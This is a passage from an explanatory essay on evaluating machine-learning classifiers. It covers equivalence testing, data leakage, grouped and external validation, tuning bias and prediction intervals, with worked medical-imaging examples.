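Singh ran equivalence tests on a much larger scale, using published answers to individual questions. The tests covered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. Of these, 1,398 used volunteers' compressed versions of older models, and 309 used one company's more recent releases. Only 4.9% of the volunte comparisons and 17.2% of the company comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 26.5% of the volunteer comparisons and 6.1% of the company comparisons. In about 70% and 78%,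 respectively, the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

McNemar's test was non-significant in 1,317 of the comparisons, but only 110 of those, or 8%, met the 2-point standard for equivalence (author's own calculation from the published counts). Treating "not significant" as "equivalent" would have produced more than 1,200 unsupported claims. Many of the compressed models may have been as good as the originals, but the tests were often too small to establish this.

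A formal equivalence test can also be based on very little data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points from three pairs of run averages. Three differences give a poor estimate of their standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for it runs from about half the observed value to about six times that value. The paper also acknowledges that its equivalence margin is as large as the effect the test was meant to rule out.

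### What equivalence on one dataset covers

Even a well-planned equivalence result applies only to one measure, on one population, under the conditions in which the data were collected. Naive Bayes and AODE were practically equivalent on the hepatitis data, but AODE scored 16.9 points higher on another of Benavoli and colleagues' datasets. Researchers need many datasets to support a claim about datasets in general. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) describes a model that estimates both the difference between two classifiers on each dataset and how that difference varies across datasets, again with a region of practical equivalence.

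Models with equal accuracy can also behave differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model and the original had identical scores, but in 128 of those they did not get exactly the same questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones.

Finally, a test on shared items compares two fitted models, and retraining can change the result. Singh compared two compression methods that each use a random sample of text to set their parameters. On mathematics problems, with the same language model, one method led by 2.2 points with one sample and trailed by 2.3 with another. The better method changed with the sample in five of eight combinations of model and test. To call two algorithms equivalent, a researcher therefore has to repeat the training as well as enlarge the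 test set. A claim about another hospital still requires photographs from that hospital.

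## What can be wrong in every fold at once, and what data would reveal it?

The five folds in the skin example scored 88%, 91%, 86%, 90% and 85%. Perhaps a mistake added 8 points to every score, and a sound experiment would have given 80%, 83%, 78%, 82% and 77%. The differences between the folds are the same in both lists, so comparing the folds would not reveal the mistake, however many photographs they contained.

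The best-documented mistake of this kind is leakage, in which information about the test items reaches the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had found leakage in a total of 294 studies across 17 fields. They regard this count as a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, raises the total to 648 studies in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper they reviewed that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression had leakage, and correcting it removed any substantial advantage.

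Leakage is easy to miss because the program runs normally. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes that the only signs may be unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves or a lack of confusion between classes.

### Copies and repeated records

If the training set contains a copy of a test item, the model can memorise the answer. The mpox study made this possible by adding altered copies of its images before splitting the data. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect on eight datasets by copying a fifth of the test items, with their labels, into the training set. This raised AUC by an average of 1.5 points out of 100. Random forests gained 2.6 points and logistic regression only 0.7, probably because random forests can memorise individual cases more easily. The effect could be larger in a study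 where nearly every test image has altered copies in the training set.

Several records from one person can inflate accuracy in every fold, even if none of them are duplicates. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which a classifier diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. If the researcher splits the records at random, the classifier can learn that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, because it has seen other records from the same people, and it scores 100% in every fold. If the researcher keeps all of each person's records in the same fold, accuracy falls to about 50%.

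Saeb and colleagues compared the two kinds of splitting on real data, 10,299 short phone recordings of 30 people walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. When they split by record, a random forest misclassified about 2% of recordings, even with data from only two people. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and 9% with all 30, and it fell to about 7% when they used more folds. In a separate simulation, where they could test the classifiers on additional simulated people, splitting by person gave an error close to the true one, while splitting by record gave a figure far too low.

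They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers that split by person. Some of that gap may come from differences in the tasks, but leakage would produce a gap in the same direction.

Splitting by record can be appropriate when the model will have earlier records from the same person, as on a phone that learns its owner's movements, but the researcher should then test it on later records. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by person leaves an important problem unfixed. For instance, if the hospital used one camera mainly for patients with the disease, the model can still learn to recognise the camera instead of the disease.

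### Preparing the data before splitting it

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 measurements on each of 60 patients, and none of the measurements is related to the disease. By chance, some will match the patients' diagnoses quite well. If the researcher picks the best-matching measurements before creating the folds, they will already match the diagnoses in every test fold. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, accuracy is 93.3% when selection comes before the split, but 51.7%, about the same as guessing, when selection uses only the training folds.

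The effect is usually smaller in real datasets. Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random numbers to each dataset and found that selecting features on the full data raised AUC by 1.9 points. Roth (2026) ran similar experiments on many more datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Selecting features too early added 0.1 points when there were fewer features than cases. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, it added 1.8 points on average and up to 10.

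Other preparation steps leak labels more directly. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of people in it who have the disease. If a postcode has only two patients and one is in the test set, that patient's diagnosis makes up half of the encoded value. Sharma tested this with random categories that carried no information. Encoding them on the full data raised the AUC of logistic regression by 5.9 points with about two cases per category, but by only 0.6 with fifty.

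Textbooks also warn against scaling measurements on the full dataset, for example by subtracting the overall mean. This breaks the rule that test items must not influence training, but Sharma and Roth both found that it barely changed AUC. The test items affect only the mean and standard deviation used for scaling, and their labels are not used. It is still safest to split first and fit every step on the training folds, which takes little extra work.

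Those experiments run the same analysis with and without the leak, so they give more conclusive evidence than comparisons of published papers. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) finds that reported accuracy rises with the severity of leakage, but the studies it compares may also differ in their patients and methods.

### Choosing settings on the reported folds

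Researchers often try several settings for an algorithm, run cross-validation with each and report the best result. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the researcher tries them all on the 500 skin photographs. Each setting's average accuracy across the folds has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If these averages have a correlation of 0.5, because they all use the same photographs, the highest of the ten will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.6 points on average. The expected excess is the same in every fold, because the researcher chose the setting for its overall average.

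Roth compared choosing the best of ten configurations by their test scores with choosing one at random. Choosing by test score gave an AUC 4.0 points higher on average and did better on 92% of 2,047 datasets. Some of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. To estimate how much was luck, Roth used an experiment in which only the random seed changed. By this estimate, luck accounted for about 90% of the gain with around 2,000 cases but only 10% with 10,000. The estimate assumes that luck works the same way in both experiments, but the trend is expected because larger test sets give less noisy scores.

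The solution is to choose the settings using only the training data. For every fold, the researcher runs a second cross-validation on the other four folds, picks the best setting, retrains with it and tests once on the fold left out. This is also called nested cross-validation, though Bates and colleagues used nesting for a different purpose, to measure uncertainty.

To check the whole analysis for leaks, Baygin and colleagues recommend shuffling the labels, repeating every step and seeing whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it stays well above that, information is leaking. But the check can miss some faults. If the researcher shuffles the labels record by record, two photographs of the same person may get different labels, so recognising the person no longer helps the model predict the label. Giving all of a person's records the same shuffled label avoids this. Neither version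 will detect a model that predicts the diagnosis from which camera was used, because shuffling breaks the link between camera and label.

### Shortcuts and missing patients

A model can also learn something that predicts the label in one dataset but not elsewhere. Suppose the hospital photographed 90% of its diseased patients with a camera in a specialist clinic and 90% of its healthy patients with a different camera. If a classifier recognises only the camera, it will be right about 90% of the time in every random fold. At a hospital with one camera, it would give every patient the same answer.

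Kapoor and Narayanan describe models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not work well on images from another, because the hospitals produced the images in subtly different ways. A shortcut can also be an ordinary column in a table. They cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it.

The sample may be unrepresentative even if the model learns nothing false. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Suppose a skin classifier is right for 90% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and a third of new patients are borderline. If the dataset contains only clear cases, the classifier will score around 90% in every fold but be right for only 80% of new patients. Splitting the data differently cannot reveal the drop,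 because the dataset has no borderline cases.

### Folds made of people, sites, periods or chemical families

Researchers can find some of these faults by holding out whole units of whatever will be new when the model is used. They would hold out all the data from some patients if the model is meant for new patients, or from some hospitals if it is meant for new hospitals.

If the researcher randomly assigns people to five folds, the folds are still exchangeable. The average score is now a better estimate for new people, but differences between the folds remain uninformative. If each fold is instead one named hospital, the folds are not exchangeable, because nobody assigned patients to hospitals at random. The hospitals' expected scores can differ, and a low score at one is a reason to examine its patients, cameras and labels.

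In *Domain-generalized representation learning for cross-chemical-family toxicity prediction*, Mahdi, Alhowyan and Obaidullah (2026) built folds from chemical families. They sorted 1,792 compounds into ten clusters of 57 to 297 compounds by properties such as molecular weight. They then trained neural networks to predict each compound's toxicity to a single-celled organism, holding out one cluster in each round. They report R², the share of the variation in toxicity that the predictions explain.

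For the weakest network, R² fell from 0.909 on validation data to 0.824 on the held-out clusters, so the unexplained share of variance nearly doubled, from 9% to 18% (author's calculation). Random folds would probably have hidden much of this loss, because similar compounds would have been in both the training and test sets.

The best network scored 0.968 on validation data and 0.966 on held-out clusters, but this small drop is less convincing because the held-out clusters may have influenced the network. Mahdi and colleagues selected their eight chemical properties partly by how well they predicted toxicity, apparently using all the compounds. They also tuned the networks to minimise error under the same leave-one-cluster-out scheme. They credit the improvement to training methods that make a network ignore differences between families. But by the paper's own definitions, each "baseline"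 uses the same training method as the network it is compared with, and the main difference is tuning. The improvements were significant across the ten folds (p < 0.05), but this does not rule out tuning as the cause, since tuning on the held-out clusters would also raise the scores in every fold.

Data can also be split by time. Roth compared random folds with training on earlier cases and testing on later ones, using training sets of matching sizes. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, random folds gave an AUC 2.3 points higher on average. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no effect, the difference was −0.6 points. The evidence for a general effect is weak, because only 57% of the 14 datasets showed a positive difference. One of the largest differences, 12 points for credit-card fraud, came from a sample of 20,000 cases and shrank to 1.3 points on the full dataset. The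 effect of time evidently depends on the problem, so a researcher who expects conditions to change should test for it directly.

### The range to expect at a new site

Suppose the skin researcher collects photographs from five hospitals and holds out one hospital at a time. The accuracies are 0.91, 0.88, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.87. These differences are worth studying, but a significance test is still a poor way to summarise them.

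As with the mpox classifier, whether the differences are significant would depend on the amount of data. For these accuracies, the chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.09 with 100 photographs from each hospital and about 0.003 with 200. Neither p-value indicates how accurate the model would be at a sixth hospital.

A prediction interval answers that question. With $\bar a$ for the mean accuracy, s for the standard deviation of the site accuracies and K for the number of sites, it is

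$$\bar a\;\pm\;t_{\text{crit}}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1K}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is 0.87, s is 0.047 and the cut-off for 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78. The margin is 2.78 × 0.047 × √1.2, or about 0.14, so the interval runs from about 0.73 to the maximum of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, from 0.81 to 0.93, but it describes the average over many hospitals, so a doctor at one new hospital needs the wider interval.

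The interval is rough. It rests on the assumptions that the five hospitals are a random sample of those where the classifier might be used, and that site accuracies are roughly normal and independent. However, any two of the five classifiers share training data from three hospitals. As Zeng and colleagues explain for ordinary folds, shared data can make scores vary less than they should, so the true range may be wider. But with 100 photographs per hospital, about half of the variance is sampling noise. The interval therefore predicts the score on a similar-sized sample at a new hospital, and the true accuracy there would probably vary less.

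The interval is much wider when there are few sites. With the same standard deviation, three sites would give a margin of about 24 points instead of 14. Ten would reduce it to 11 and twenty to 10. Beyond that it hardly shrinks, because adding sites makes the average more precise but does not make individual hospitals' scores more alike. Baygin and colleagues likewise note that holding out each centre in a three-centre study gives three valuable experiments but cannot precisely describe the population of all possible centres.

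The calculation also works for the toxicity study. For a new chemical cluster, the weakest network's R² would be between about 0.73 and 0.92, and the best network's between 0.94 and 0.99 (author's own calculation from the published means and standard deviations, treating the clusters as independent and R² as roughly normal). If tuning inflated the best network's scores, the second interval is too high as well. Mahdi and colleagues publish only the mean and standard deviation over the folds, so a chemist cannot see which cluster was hardest to predict.

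### Data collected elsewhere

Holding out whole units, such as hospitals, can still leave a fault in every fold. If the researcher selected features or settings using data from all the hospitals, each held-out hospital has already influenced the model. External validation avoids this by testing a finished model on data collected separately.

| Fault | Do folds of whole people reveal it? | Do folds of whole hospitals reveal it? | Does external data reveal it? |
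|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or repeated records | Yes, if copies stay with their source | Yes, if each person attended one hospital | Yes, if no person is in both datasets |
| Feature selection on all the data | No | No | Yes |
| Tuning on the reported folds | No | No | Yes |
| Shortcut through a camera or site | No | Often, if the shortcut differs between hospitals | Often, if the shortcut is absent or different there |
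| Missing kinds of patient | No | Only if some hospitals included them | Only if the new data include them |

A second dataset with a different name may not be external. In *Lung cancer classification and severity estimation using vision transformer-IPCNN*, Nithya and Vidhyapathi (2026) trained a network on 80% of the lung scan data in a collection called LIDC-IDRI, using a single split, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on the rest. They then trained it on LIDC-IDRI and tested it on 445 patients from another collection, LUNA16, where its accuracy was 96.9%. They take the small drop of 0.4 points as evidence that the model generalises. But the organisers of LUNA16 selected its scans from LIDC-IDRI, and the paper's description of the datasets includes no step to remove shared scans. The network may therefore have trained on some of the scans it was tested on. If the scans are treated as independent,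 the 95% interval for the drop is about −1.8 to 2.6 points (author's own calculation), so the sample size was reasonable, but a larger sample from the same source would not have solved the problem of shared scans.

When the external data really are separate, researchers can still repeat the mistake they make with folds. Suppose the skin classifier gets 90% of 1,000 photographs right at its own hospital and about 84% of 80 photographs at another. The difference has a standard error of

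$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{1000}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{80}}\approx 0.042,$$

which gives p of about 0.15 (or 0.09 if the test pools the two accuracies to calculate the standard error). A researcher might report that performance did not drop significantly and conclude that the classifier generalises to new hospitals. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2 to 14 points. The classifier could be slightly better at the second hospital, or it could make more than twice as many errors there.

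Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 80 external photographs. Even with a million photographs from the first hospital, the interval for the drop in accuracy would be about −2 to 14 points. If accuracy really drops by 6 points, this experiment has only about a 30% chance of detecting it, and the researcher would need about 365 external photographs to raise that to 80%. If there is really no drop, showing that any drop is less than 5 points would take about 290. The researcher should also report an interval for the external accuracy, here about 74% to 90%, because a doctor at the second hospital cares more about that accuracy than about the comparison.

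If the drop is real, its cause may not be obvious. Roth cites a new ImageNet test set, built to match the original, on which every model lost between 11 and 14 points of accuracy. Roth attributes the loss to years of reusing the original test set, but slightly harder photographs in the new one could also have caused it. Conversely, if the second hospital has fewer borderline patients, its easier cases can hide a real weakness by making the two scores look alike. The researcher should therefore compare the patients as well as the scores.

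Testing at one external hospital also provides very little evidence about hospitals in general. With 10,000 photographs from that hospital, the researcher would know the classifier's accuracy there to within a percentage point, but would still have no estimate of how much accuracy varies between hospitals. Hospitals that share data with researchers may have newer equipment, more specialists and more carefully checked labels than those that do not, so results from them may not apply to a small clinic.

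External data also become less useful as a test when they are reused. If the researcher sees the 84%, adjusts the classifier and tests it again on the same 80 photographs, the photographs have become part of its development. The next score will be too high for the same reason that the best score from ten settings is too high.

### Changing the conditions deliberately

Because real hospitals differ in many ways at once, a researcher may want to run a stress test, which changes one condition and keeps everything else the same. For example, the researcher could darken 200 held-out photographs to imitate poor lighting and run the same fitted classifier on both versions. If darkening makes 12 correct predictions wrong and 2 wrong predictions correct, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 8.7. This interval is much narrower than two separate sets of 200 photographs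 would give, because each photograph is compared with its own darkened version.

A stress test can also reveal shortcuts. The researcher could cover the affected skin in every photograph, then train and test a new classifier on what is left. If it does much better than guessing, the background contains clues to the diagnosis. This would show that a shortcut is available, but not that the original classifier used it. As a related check, Baygin and colleagues suggest removing variables connected with the device to see whether performance falls.

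Stress tests identify the cause of a failure better than external validation does, but darkening a photograph only approximates taking one in a dark room. In a dark room, the camera would also add noise and change the colours, and the photographer might hold it differently. A classifier that passes separate tests for darkness and blur may still fail when a photograph is both dark and blurred.

Both approaches are weakest for conditions that nobody has sampled or thought of. If 1% of new patients have a tattoo over the affected skin, a set of 80 external photographs will contain no such patient about 45% of the time. Even if it contains one or two, they will reveal almost nothing about the classifier's accuracy on patients with tattoos. A researcher who thinks of tattoos in advance can seek out these patients, and 100 photographs of them would give a better estimate of that accuracy than thousands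 taken at random.
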